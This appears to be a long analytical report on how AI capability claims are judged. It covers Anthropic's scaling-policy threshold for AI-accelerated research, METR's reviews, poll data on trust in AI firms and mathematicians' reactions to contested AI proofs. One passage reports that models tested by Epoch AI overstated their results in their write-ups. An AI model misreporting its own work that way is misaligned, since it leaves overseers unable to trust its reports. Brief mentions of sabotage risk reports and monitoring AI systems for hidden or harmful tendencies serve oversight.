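Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, used to sort safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. A model needed ASL-3 protection if it could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied ASL-3 as a precaution because it didn't know whether the model could do this. In one trial, people planning how to acquire a biological weapon scored about 2.5 times as high with Opus 4 as people who had only the internet. Anthropic explained in its announcement, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 protections*, that it couldn't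 clearly rule out the danger for Opus 4, though it had done so for every earlier model.

The protections for Opus 4 included programs that screen conversations for dangerous requests, rewards for people who find ways around the safeguards, and stronger security against theft of the model. Anthropic's failure to show that the model was safe was enough reason to use them, even without proof that it was dangerous.

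### How the wording changed

Anthropic's threshold for AI research has changed several times, as the policy's update log shows (Anthropic (2026) keeps it on the policy's web page).

| Version | Threshold for AI research |
|---|---|
| 2.1, March 2025 | Two levels: the ability to "fully automate entry-level AI research work", and "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling" |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Included AI that would "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" |
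| 3.1, April 2026 | Made clear that the doubling refers to progress in AI capabilities and not to researchers' productivity |

Effective scaling means growth in computing power and in the efficiency of algorithms, taken together. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, gives two ways to meet the threshold. Anthropic's models might be able to replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. Or AI progress might accelerate dramatically, which requires all of the following:

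- Anthropic must "observe or expect" progress in overall capabilities at double the earlier rate.
- The earlier rate means both what Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest progress it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
- It must be plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff or computing power.
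- The trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration if it continues.

Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. Anthropic gives the example of a normal year in which computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. At double the rate, the year's gain would be 9 × 9 = 81.

The policy no longer includes a threshold for automating entry-level work. Anthropic concedes that it may be sensible to add earlier thresholds that are easier to measure and trigger lighter duties. The baseline is also harder to beat, since the fastest stretch of past progress is normally faster than the average. However, the word "expect" allows Anthropic to act on a forecast, before any model has shown the doubling. The policy doesn't specify how confident Anthropic must be in that forecast.

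### From faster researchers to faster progress

Many of Anthropic's published figures describe how much faster its staff work, which is easy to confuse with the threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why researchers must work far more than twice as fast before progress doubles. Ajeya Cotra works at METR, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, but wrote the post in a personal capacity and had no part in METR's study of Anthropic.

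The argument uses the numbers from the policy's own example. AI assistance doesn't give a company more chips, so if computing power still triples each year, algorithms have to provide the remaining 81 / 3 = 27-fold gain. Since 27 is 3³, algorithms must improve three times as fast as before. But researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that computing power and researchers' labour matter equally, in which case tripling the pace of algorithmic progress takes 3² = 9 times as much labour.

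Under these assumptions, if AI multiplies the researchers' labour by L, overall progress speeds up by a factor of

(1 + √L) / 2

| Speed-up in researchers' labour | Speed-up in overall progress |
|---|---|
| 2× | 1.2× |
| 4× | 1.5× |
| 9× | 2× |
| 12× | 2.2× |

The model is crude, and Cotra estimates that doubling progress takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. Cotra adds that this multiple rises over time, because researchers use up the easy ideas sooner, and guesses that it is now about 10. Anthropic's staff informally report a 12-fold speed-up, approximately, from the company's internal models.

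### The evidence for each model

| Models | Main evidence | Anthropic's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Tests of research skill; survey of heavy users | Not met |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Internal tests; monitoring for acceleration; staff survey | Not met, but harder to rule out |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first half of 2026 | Benchmark trend; staff survey | Not met; speed-up "well short of" 2× |
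| All models up to 15 July 2026 | Early signs of faster progress inside the company | Not met; "less than a factor of 2" |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, November 2026 | Judgement that it isn't close to replacing research staff | Not met, "though this assessment is uncertain" |

Tests were the first kind of evidence to stop being useful. By the time of Opus 4.5, the model passed nearly all of Anthropic's tests of AI research skill, so they could show little about how much further its ability went. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that confidently ruling out that a model had crossed the threshold for entry-level work required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". It had responded by promising a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. This was a partial version of the precaution it took in May 2025, since Anthropic accepted some of the work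 that crossing the threshold would have required without declaring that a model had crossed it.

Anthropic then relied more on staff surveys. Heavy users of Opus 4.5 reported a median productivity gain of 2× and a mean above 3×, according to a post that wunan quoted in *wunan's shortform*. Wunan didn't believe it, and there was good reason for doubt. In 2025 METR had timed experienced programmers on real tasks with and without AI tools. The programmers thought the tools had made them about 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer when using them.

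METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risk from automated research and concluded that the survey provided little evidence either way. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests. It would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists Anthropic's internal tests and its monitoring for signs of acceleration among the many pieces of evidence that weren't public.

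For Mythos Preview, the survey figure rose to 4×. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks Anthropic to publish the survey question and how long people spent answering it, or to say so if it doesn't take the survey seriously. In a separate survey, METR (2026) distinguished between how much faster people work and how much more valuable their output is. Answers about speed probably run high because people take on extra tasks they would have skipped if AI didn't make them quick.

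Anthropic also measured output directly. *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. In July, METR (2026) estimated what this might mean for researchers' productivity. One version of the calculation, which allowed for AI helping more with unimportant code than important code, gave a gain of 2.3 to 2.7 times. The real figure could be lower if AI writes wordier code or if engineers write programs that contribute little to research. By the formula above, even a true gain of 2.5 times would speed up overall progress by a factor of only about 1.3. The code figures were therefore compatible with Anthropic's claim that Mythos Preview's effect fell "well short of" 2×.

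Anthropic measured progress more directly with an index that combines many benchmark scores, based on one devised by Epoch AI. Before Mythos Preview, its best models had gained about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that trend, which put it about five months ahead of schedule. The jump could have been a one-off, however, and the next public model, Opus 4.7, was less capable and fell back to the old trend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, agrees that the public models alone are consistent with a one-off, but argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule it out. As newer models were added to the data, the estimated speed-up rose from at least 1.5× in the system card published with Opus 5.5 in September to about 1.7× in a later card for a Haiku model.

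### The August risk report

In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page report on the risks from its models. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as "low", but *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the document, observes that it did so with noticeably less conviction than before. Anthropic said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

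METR saw the unredacted version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2, and that the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator (a measure that responds before benchmark scores do) implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

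METR was right about this. A figure of 1.97 is less than 2, but a reader who sees only "less than a factor of 2" could reasonably imagine 1.3. The uncertainty in such an estimate is also far larger than 0.03, so the figures couldn't show which side of the threshold Anthropic was on. In Anthropic's defence, it thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, and METR agreed with its main conclusion about danger. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged catastrophic risk from the July models to be low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

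Under the reasoning Anthropic used for Opus 4, a plausible crossing of the threshold would have been enough to trigger the safeguards. The 2026 standard is instead whether Anthropic has determined that the threshold "is met". Because the estimate was so close to the threshold, the outcome depended on which standard Anthropic used.

### METR's assessment of October 2026

METR's review came out on 5 November alongside a broader study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for over eleven weeks between August and October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment,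 though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a true figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The main published evidence is Anthropic's benchmark index, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

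That interval covers only some of the uncertainty. Other reasonable analyses of the same data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR offers two explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise and weaken the case for a doubling. Alternatively, its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are, which would not weaken the case.

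The threshold also requires AI to be a plausible cause. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the speed-up. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. If the rate of progress has doubled and AI supplies 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.8 times its earlier level. This would satisfy the policy, which doesn't require AI to account for the whole doubling.

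Readers can't check most of the reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR writes that the company redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it had removed confidential details that might speed up its competitors. That is a sensible reason, since a detailed account of how AI accelerates research could help rivals accelerate theirs. But it leaves outsiders in much the same position as AlphaChip's critics, who could not see the chip blocks on which Google based its best evidence. In this case, though, METR, which doesn't sell AI models, saw the evidence and was free to disclose that Anthropic had redacted it.

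Reactions differed mainly in how surprised people were. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) called the central finding significant but noted that much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, so it may not carry over to messier work. Cotra considered the finding the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years and wrote on 6 November that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed its threshold. Mowshowitz was surprised only that METR's staff had expected so little. He noted that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of just 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

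### The stock-market filing

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, and its prospectus had to describe the risks to investors. Zinner compared three versions.

| Filed | What Anthropic wrote about acceleration |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not notice a significant acceleration "until after it has occurred" |
| 2 November | It had failed to notice one in time in the past, and "may imminently meet" its threshold |
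| 10 November | It had met the threshold |

The last version also dropped Anthropic's statement that none of its current models exceeded the threshold. In its place, the company said it had based its decision on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, it had published its conclusion that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, did not meet the threshold. The two statements are consistent because the earlier one covered only that model, while the decision was about where the company's research is heading.

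Declaring the threshold met on the basis of expected acceleration was still convenient for Anthropic, which avoided saying whether METR's measurements showed that it had already been met and whether its own August verdict had been wrong. METR's interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so Anthropic could honestly regard the observed evidence as inconclusive. But the decision now depends on forecasts that outsiders can't examine. METR says Anthropic's redactions kept it from describing forecasts for future models, and Anthropic doesn't specify in the filing which models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when.

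There is still a good argument for acting on forecasts. A benchmark score measures a model finished some time ago, so by the time scores show a faster trend, the faster research is well under way. A company that waits for this proof will be late with its safeguards, as Anthropic admitted when it wrote that it had missed an earlier acceleration.

The filing also gives reason to doubt that a company would rather say no. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) offered 825 million shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each, or roughly $58 billion to $64 billion. Investors can sue over a prospectus that leaves out an important risk, which gives a company a strong reason to disclose one. Some investors may also like a company whose products speed up its own research. Both points made a "yes" in November 2026 less damaging to the company than it might appear, though neither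 shows that Anthropic's decision was insincere.

### What the answer commits Anthropic to

The duties that follow are milder than those of May 2025, when Anthropic tied a specific set of protections to a specific model. Under the current policy, it plans to do the following at this threshold:

- complete ambitious research projects on protecting its models from the best-equipped attackers
- keep central records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by staff or by AI systems
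- test its models systematically for hidden or harmful tendencies
- become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than all the outsiders in its reward programmes combined
- publish its progress in risk reports, with at least one outside reviewer.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic commits to pursuing the relevant goals in a public document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap. Anthropic describes those goals as public targets it will grade itself against, not hard commitments. It had launched the security projects by April, seven months before it declared the threshold met.

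The policy also recommends stronger measures for the whole industry, under which any developer at this threshold should be able to argue convincingly that even teams backed by leading states couldn't steal its models and that its own chief executive couldn't misuse them. Anthropic says it can't commit to these measures alone, because a careful company that paused might leave the lead to careless ones. The concern is reasonable, but it makes the most demanding safeguards depend on what rivals do as well as on whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold. In the filing, the company said it was still "evaluating the implications".

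### Epoch AI's test of automated research

A month before METR's report, Epoch AI published *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), a test whose results seemed to support the opposite conclusion. Models had to invent an AI training method as good as one that people had recently found and the models had not been exposed to. Even with thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but didn't fully solve the task, and their scores are hard to interpret because the models had already been exposed to the human method.

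*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from AI as Normal Technology, also supports this with two case studies based on unpublished research questions. The AI agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. Agents do much better on tasks where they can easily check whether they have succeeded.

These findings don't contradict METR's, because Epoch AI tested whether a model could do research alone, while METR estimated how much faster people progress with AI's help. AI research consists of many kinds of work, and Epoch AI has listed over sixty tasks, rating each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. Suppose a researcher spends 80% of the time writing code and running experiments, and 20% deciding what to try. If AI makes the coding and experiments ten times as fast but can't help decide what to try, a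 project takes 8% + 20% = 28% of the time it used to, so the researcher works about 3.6 times as fast.

By Cotra's reasoning, a labour speed-up of 3.6 times would make overall progress only about 1.4 times as fast. Even if coding and experiments were instant, the researcher would work five times as fast as before, and overall progress would be 1.6 times as fast. Doubling overall progress would need a ninefold labour speed-up, which is impossible if more than a ninth of the work gets no help from AI. So if METR's central estimate is right, either Cotra's model is too simple or AI now helps with nearly everything researchers do, including choosing what to try. Both are possible. Researchers may have learned to replace careful thought with large numbers of AI-run experiments, and Anthropic's staff use unreleased models that Epoch AI did not test.

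### Thresholds at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also have thresholds for AI that accelerates AI research. The table compares Anthropic's current wording with one threshold from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and one from Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI, "Critical" level | Google DeepMind, "uplift" level |
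|---|---|---|---|
| Speed-up required | 2× | 5× | Substantial, with 2× as an example |
| Compared with | Expected and fastest earlier progress without much help from AI | Progress in 2024 | Earlier rates of progress |
| Evidence | Observed or expected | Sustained for several months | A model has caused the speed-up or could do so |
| Other way to qualify | AI could replace all research staff | AI researcher better than any human | Separate threshold for replacing a research team |

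If AI doubled a company's rate of progress, the company would meet Anthropic's threshold and probably Google DeepMind's, but would fall well short of OpenAI's higher threshold. A model meets OpenAI's lower threshold, called "High", if it helps every OpenAI researcher as much as "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant" would. This lower threshold concerns help to individual researchers, so a company could reach it long before its overall progress doubled. Someone who read that one company had "crossed its AI research threshold" would therefore learn little about how it compared with the others.

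People can disagree about what a threshold requires even when it is published. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework, and so possibly California's Senate Bill 53, when it released the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model "High" for its ability to carry out cyberattacks. The Midas Project said this rating required safeguards against the model pursuing harmful aims of its own, and that OpenAI had not put them in place.

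OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law. It said the framework required those safeguards only if a model had both a high cyber rating and the ability to work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability. It conceded that the wording was ambiguous. OpenAI had no definitive test of a model's ability to work independently, and relied on indirect ones. So although it had openly declared that the model crossed the cyber threshold, whether the safeguards were required depended on how OpenAI interpreted the framework and judged the model's ability to work independently.

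## What surveys and experts' conduct show about trust

American polls recorded a modest loss of trust in AI and AI companies between 2025 and 2026, but they can't show that contested milestone claims caused it. Mathematicians' conduct is better evidence, because they followed the disputes closely and some publicly changed their behavior. By September 2026, many had lost trust in AI companies but still accepted AI's results and used AI tools.

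### What the polls measured

Polls on "trust in AI" don't all measure the same thing. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) covers trust in businesses that use AI. Laughlin's *The AI Trust Report* (2026) presents two sets of figures from the polling company Morning Consult, one from polls on trust in AI generally and one from continuous tracking of whether people trust particular AI brands "to do the right thing". Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* describes a repeated survey on confidence in AI to act in the public interest.

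| Source | Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | Trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly | 31% in 2025 | 27% in 2026 |
| Laughlin | Do not trust AI at all | 27% in August 2025 | 36% in May 2026 |
| Laughlin | Average net trust in ten AI brands (share who trust minus share who distrust) | About 12 in October 2025 | 8.5 in April 2026 |
| Rutgers | Have confidence in AI to act in the public interest | 46% in late 2024 | 46% in summer 2026 |

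Gallup's figure was even lower in 2023 and 2024, so the latest fall reversed only part of an earlier rise. Adults under 30 changed most, from 30% to 20%. According to Bentley University, Gallup's partner in the survey, the question was "How much do you trust businesses to use artificial intelligence responsibly?" Someone with no opinion of OpenAI could answer "not at all" while thinking of an employer that screens job applications with AI.

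The overall Rutgers figure stayed flat, but Democrats' confidence fell from 56% to 44% while Republicans' rose from 45% to 56%. It's hard to see why a false claim about a mathematics problem would push the two parties in opposite directions. Rutgers surveyed about 5,000 people each time, but the latest sample came from an online panel and was not random, so the figures are less certain than its size suggests.

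Two other surveys show levels of trust but no trend. In November 2026 the Pew Research Center asked 1,754 adults about the leaders of technology companies. Ludwig (2026), in *Key finding*, reports that 33% had confidence in them to act in the public's best interests. According to *One in three Americans has confidence in tech company leaders, Pew finds* (2026), only 4% had a great deal of confidence, and about the same share as for tech leaders overall, 32%, had confidence in elected officials. Pew's interviews ran from 16 to 23 November, and Alpöge released the Riemann proof on the 20th, but a single survey can't show whether the proof changed anyone's mind.

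NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that half of 1,090 adults surveyed in November 2025 trusted information from AI at least to some extent. The share was 80% among people who used AI daily in their personal lives and 20% among those who never did. NORC suggests that familiarity builds confidence, but people who already trust AI are also more likely to start using it.

### Why one announcement can't explain a fall

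In the brand tracking, trust climbed through the disputes over o3 and Llama 4 in April 2025 and the olympiad in July, then peaked in October, the month of OpenAI's false claim about ten Erdős problems. Laughlin links the decline that followed to other bad news of late 2025, including layoffs that technology companies attributed to AI, mental-health and privacy incidents involving chatbots, and the spread of deepfakes. Far more people probably heard about those than about the deleted post about the Erdős problems.

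Comparing companies is a better way to test whether contested claims caused the fall. If they did, the companies that made them should have lost the most trust. Between April 2025 and April 2026, OpenAI's net trust fell by 2.2 points, only about a point more than the average fall of 1.3 for the other nine brands. xAI and Perplexity, which had made none of the disputed claims, each lost more than five points. Google's Gemini gained six, although the argument over Google's chip-layout program was still unsettled.

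Even OpenAI's 2.2 points could be chance. In a net score, each person counts as +1, −1 or 0. If a share q of people have an opinion and the score is fairly close to zero, random sampling can move the difference between two surveys of n people by up to about

1.96 × √(2q/n)

in 95% of cases. About 56% of Americans have an opinion of OpenAI, and Morning Consult surveys between 700 and 5,000 people per brand each month. With 5,000 people the formula gives almost 3 points, and with 700 it gives almost 8.

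Figures from other countries also count against a general effect. Over the same year, net trust in ChatGPT rose in 12 of the 15 countries for which Laughlin gives a change, and fell only in the United States, Canada and Australia. AI companies make their announcements worldwide, but the English-language press probably covered the disputes most closely. That could explain some of this pattern, though trust also rose in Britain. *Trust in tech companies dropped globally* (Jones, 2026) reports that a survey by the public relations firm Edelman found a worldwide fall of 3 points going into 2026, but the survey asked about technology companies in general.

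An experiment could isolate the effect of exaggeration on trust. Researchers would randomly assign people to read an accurate announcement, an exaggerated one, or an exaggerated one followed by a correction. They would then ask everyone how much they trusted the result, the company and AI research as a whole. Other influences on trust, such as layoffs and deepfakes, would affect all three groups equally, so any difference beyond chance would come from the announcements. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in trust from 30% to 27%, the experiment would need about 3,500 people in each group. It would measure reactions just after reading, which may not last.

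### Whether the public noticed

Many Americans don't know these companies well enough to lose trust in them. In Laughlin's figures for March and April 2026, 44% had no opinion of OpenAI and 73% had no opinion of Anthropic.

People who do have opinions seem to worry mostly about other things. Morning Consult offered respondents 16 criticisms of AI companies, and the most common were that the companies' products had spread misinformation (39%) and threatened jobs (38%). None of the 16 was about exaggerated achievements, so the poll didn't measure how common that complaint is. Only 12% agreed that the companies' leaders were generally credible and trustworthy, and only 28% agreed that untrustworthy people ran the companies, so at least 60% endorsed neither statement.

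The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offers a rough test of whether mathematical milestones reach the public. The center surveyed about 1,300 adults in February and March 2026 and again in June and July, with 1,241 taking part both times. Between the surveys, OpenAI announced its proof about the unit distance problem, which impressed mathematicians more than any earlier AI result. The share of Americans who had heard at least a moderate amount about AI went from 78% to 76%, and the share who expected AI to harm the country went from 42% to 39%, the latter change well within the range of chance. Opposition to new local data centers rose from 49% to 61%, so the survey could detect a real change in opinion. If a celebrated proof had so little effect, a false claim, which OpenAI withdrew within about a day, probably had even less.

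The Navier–Stokes dispute of September 2026 may have reached more people, since it made general news as far away as India. But the Annenberg, Rutgers and Morning Consult surveys had all finished by then, so they could not measure its effect. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Scripps News, 2026) reports a poll from the following month in which 64% thought AI was developing too fast. People can hold that view because they believe the companies' claims, so the result does not necessarily show distrust.

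Surveys also show little sign that the earlier disputes damaged trust in science. *State of the facts 2026* (AP-NORC, 2026) found that Americans still relied on data and expertise to judge whether information was factual, as they had in 2024. *Americans’ confidence in scientists* (Kikuchi, 2026) reports that most Americans trust scientists to act in the public's best interests. Their confidence is lower than before the COVID-19 pandemic, but the decline began long before most of these disputes.

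### Tao and the Association for Human Mathematics

Terence Tao is the clearest case of an expert whose attitude to AI companies changed. Quanta Magazine's *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* (June 2026) described how people use proof-checking software to split a problem into small pieces, solve them separately and combine the results. Around the same time, Tao appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI.

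On 9 September, the day after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, he wrote on his blog about "that infamous advertisement". Howlett quotes him in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion* as saying that companies were racing to build powerful, autonomous AI "regardless of their actual value to society". Two days later he posted the Fields medallists' declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), which accepts that AI models can now "solve major outstanding problems in many fields of mathematics".

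Tao still believed in AI's ability. He objected to what the companies were using it for, which fits his earlier enthusiasm for tools that help people work together. He also kept using AI: guest posts on his blog that September and October, including one that announced a new Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (2026), carry a note that AI had converted them from another file format. At the end of October he drew attention to a British academy's report that named independent verification as a priority. In *The mathematical sciences in an AI-enabled world*, Tao (2026) also quotes the report's view that people will still be needed to assess how reliable AI's results are.

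In the same week as Tao's blog comment, a group of mathematicians, many of them leaders in their subjects, launched the Association for Human Mathematics. Howlett reports that they had begun work on it before the Navier–Stokes announcement. Naomi Sweeting of MIT, an early signatory of the declaration, told him that people had felt "for a while" that the relationship between mathematics and AI companies was harmful. Loh (2026), in *Why Do We Need Human Mathematicians Anymore?*, writes that open letters had been appearing for months and that OpenAI's announcement made them more intense. The distrust therefore predates the September dispute, though the dispute probably spread it.

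One of those earlier letters was the Leiden Declaration of June 2026, which the International Mathematical Union endorsed. Its co-author Michael Harris of Columbia University writes in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* (2026) that optimists and pessimists alike worry about claims that industry publicity amplifies and the media repeat uncritically. But he objects to such claims because they distort the purpose of mathematics, which is to expand human understanding, and even an accurate announcement could do that.

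Mathematicians' dealings with OpenAI showed the break in trust. In early August, leading mathematicians went to the company's San Francisco offices to discuss what would be left for people to do (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). On 10 September, OpenAI withdrew its sponsorship of a mathematics event at Caltech after researchers criticised the company (The Pioneer, *OpenAI’s maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust*, 2026).

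It is harder to say how many mathematicians feel this way, because people who sign letters and start associations tend to have strong views. On Mastodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) wrote that "(most of?)" the mathematical community had rightly scorned an AI company's conduct, and was right to be unsure about "most". In *The Future of Mathematics*, Avigad (2026) found the responses on mathematicians' blogs "generally positive and encouraging", which surprised people he met from technology startups.

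### Whether exaggeration breeds disbelief

A common worry is that people will dismiss real advances if companies keep exaggerating. The best support comes from chip design, where many researchers still doubt Google's claims after six years, but mainly because Google has not published the evidence needed to check them. In mathematics, specialists accepted OpenAI's unit distance proof even though the company had made a false claim about the Erdős problems seven months earlier.

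A simple calculation shows why checking makes such a difference. Suppose you used to think that 90% of a company's announced proofs were correct, and after some exaggerations you think only 50% are. If all you have is a press release, your confidence in the next proof falls from 90% to 50%. Now suppose a checker accepts every correct proof and one wrong proof in a thousand. Once it accepts the new proof, your confidence is

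0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.001) = 99.9%

If you trusted the company as much as before, it would be 99.99%. The loss of trust matters a great deal to someone who has only the company's word, but hardly at all to someone who relies on the checker.

Daniel Litt's judgements followed the evidence. He rejected most of the First Proof answers he saw but soon accepted the unit distance proof. By August 2026 he was telling the Inquirer that there was a chance "human expertise in mathematics is totally lost", which he would not fear if he thought AI companies were bluffing.

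Students may put too much trust in claims that AI has reached a milestone. *AI, Mathematics, Education, and a public goods problem* (Ranade, 2026) describes one student who came to office hours the day after the Navier–Stokes announcement and asked for "some therapy", and another who had lost motivation because models could now "do everything with just a prompt". But OpenAI's proof had needed thousands of agents and help from staff. Headlines that leave out such conditions may do harm by discouraging people who take them at face value.

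Among the public, too, belief in AI's abilities has held up better than trust in the companies. Gallup found that from 2023 to 2026, the share of Americans who thought AI was worse than people at driving a car fell by seven points, and the share who thought it was worse at giving medical advice fell by five. Most of those who changed their minds now think AI does these things about as well as people.

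AI use has also kept growing, but it is weak evidence of trust. Rutgers reports that the share of Americans who had used a major AI tool rose from 50% to 72% between late 2024 and summer 2026, and that 48% of daily users are worried about AI. Mathematicians have similarly mixed views. Ilka Agricola, who chairs the International Mathematical Union's publishing committee, told Scientific American that AI can be "extremely useful and helpful" but that this was getting lost in the "huge mess around it". Even Buckmaster reportedly kept using OpenAI's Codex after the September dispute.

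The episode that most hurt OpenAI's standing with mathematicians involved a correct proof. They objected to how the company had treated other researchers, how it had assigned credit, and what it saw as the purpose of mathematics. More accurate announcements would not have answered those objections, although disclosing more about how OpenAI trained its model might have answered some of them.

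## What the cases share, where they differ, and how to write a threshold

In this table, a claim is "upheld with a narrower meaning" if the result is sound but supports less than most readers concluded from it.

| Claim | Unusual condition | Who judged it, and how | Time taken | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero beats Stockfish | One minute for every move; Stockfish short of memory | Chess programmers, through DeepMind's longer match and the volunteers' Leela | 12 to 18 months | Upheld, by a smaller margin |
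| AlphaChip lays out chips at least as well as engineers | Best evidence comes from secret chip blocks | University researchers, by rerunning it on open designs; *Nature*, by a second peer review | Over six years so far | Unresolved |
| o3 sets records on ARC-AGI and FrontierMath | Unreleased model; very heavy computing | ARC Prize and Epoch AI, by testing the released model | Four months | Upheld with a narrower meaning on ARC-AGI; FrontierMath score unconfirmed |
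| Two models reach olympiad gold | Undisclosed computing power and selection of answers | Olympiad coordinators for Google; three former medallists for OpenAI | Days | Upheld with a narrower meaning |
| GPT-5 solves ten open Erdős problems | "Open" meant only that the website's owner knew of no solution | The owner, by explaining his label | About a day | Withdrawn |
| OpenAI's model solves Navier–Stokes | A specially designed force acts on the fluid | Lean, and experts who compared the formal statement with the official one | Days; prize undecided | Upheld with a narrower meaning |
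| Alpöge and Claude prove the Riemann hypothesis | No readable proof | Lean and Mathlib volunteers, with several proof checkers | About a day | Upheld |
| AI wins olympiad gold by the end of 2025 (bets and markets) | Some rules required a public model | Christiano, by his own rules; Polymarket, by those of two prizes | Nearly five months for the bet | Yes in the bet; price near zero on Polymarket |
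| Anthropic's models have not doubled the pace of AI progress | The company writes the threshold and tests itself | Anthropic, with METR reviewing the evidence | About a year | Replaced by "met", on the basis of a forecast |

### Three patterns and their exceptions

In most of these cases, people accepted the result and argued about the comparison or the conclusion. AlphaZero won its games, and both olympiad models wrote sound proofs. One exception is the Erdős claim, where the result itself was false. Another is Anthropic's threshold, where the disputed quantity is an estimated rate of progress. Unlike a chess game or a proof, which anyone can inspect, that estimate depends on which data and baseline the analyst chooses.

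The pattern may also be partly due to selection. These cases became well known because serious claims met serious objections, and a faked score would probably have been discredited too early to become well known. We can't estimate how often AI results are false from nine such cases.

Disputes also tend to end quickly when outsiders can easily check the claim. One program checked the Riemann proof in about three minutes. AlphaChip's critics needed over 21,000 processor-hours for a single design and still couldn't see Google's chip blocks. AlphaZero is an exception. Nobody outside DeepMind could run it, but most of its critics changed their minds within about a year, after DeepMind answered their objections with new matches.

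Navier–Stokes is an exception in the other direction. Checking the proof was quick, but two weeks later Howlett was still describing its route to the prize as "a controversial loophole". Lean could confirm that OpenAI had proved one of the official versions of the problem, but not that it was the version people cared about. A quick check settles only the question it tests, so it helps to agree on that question beforehand.

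The reaction to the Navier–Stokes proof showed that a correct result does not by itself restore trust in the company that announces it. A proof checker can't settle an argument about whose ideas a company used. Howlett's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* describes rumours about the proof's origins that were circulating before the announcement, and OpenAI's denial of them.

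DeepMind is the counterexample, since it could address chess programmers' complaints about the settings of a match by playing another match with those settings fixed. But OpenAI could not answer the complaints about its treatment of Buckmaster by producing more mathematics.

### What to put in writing

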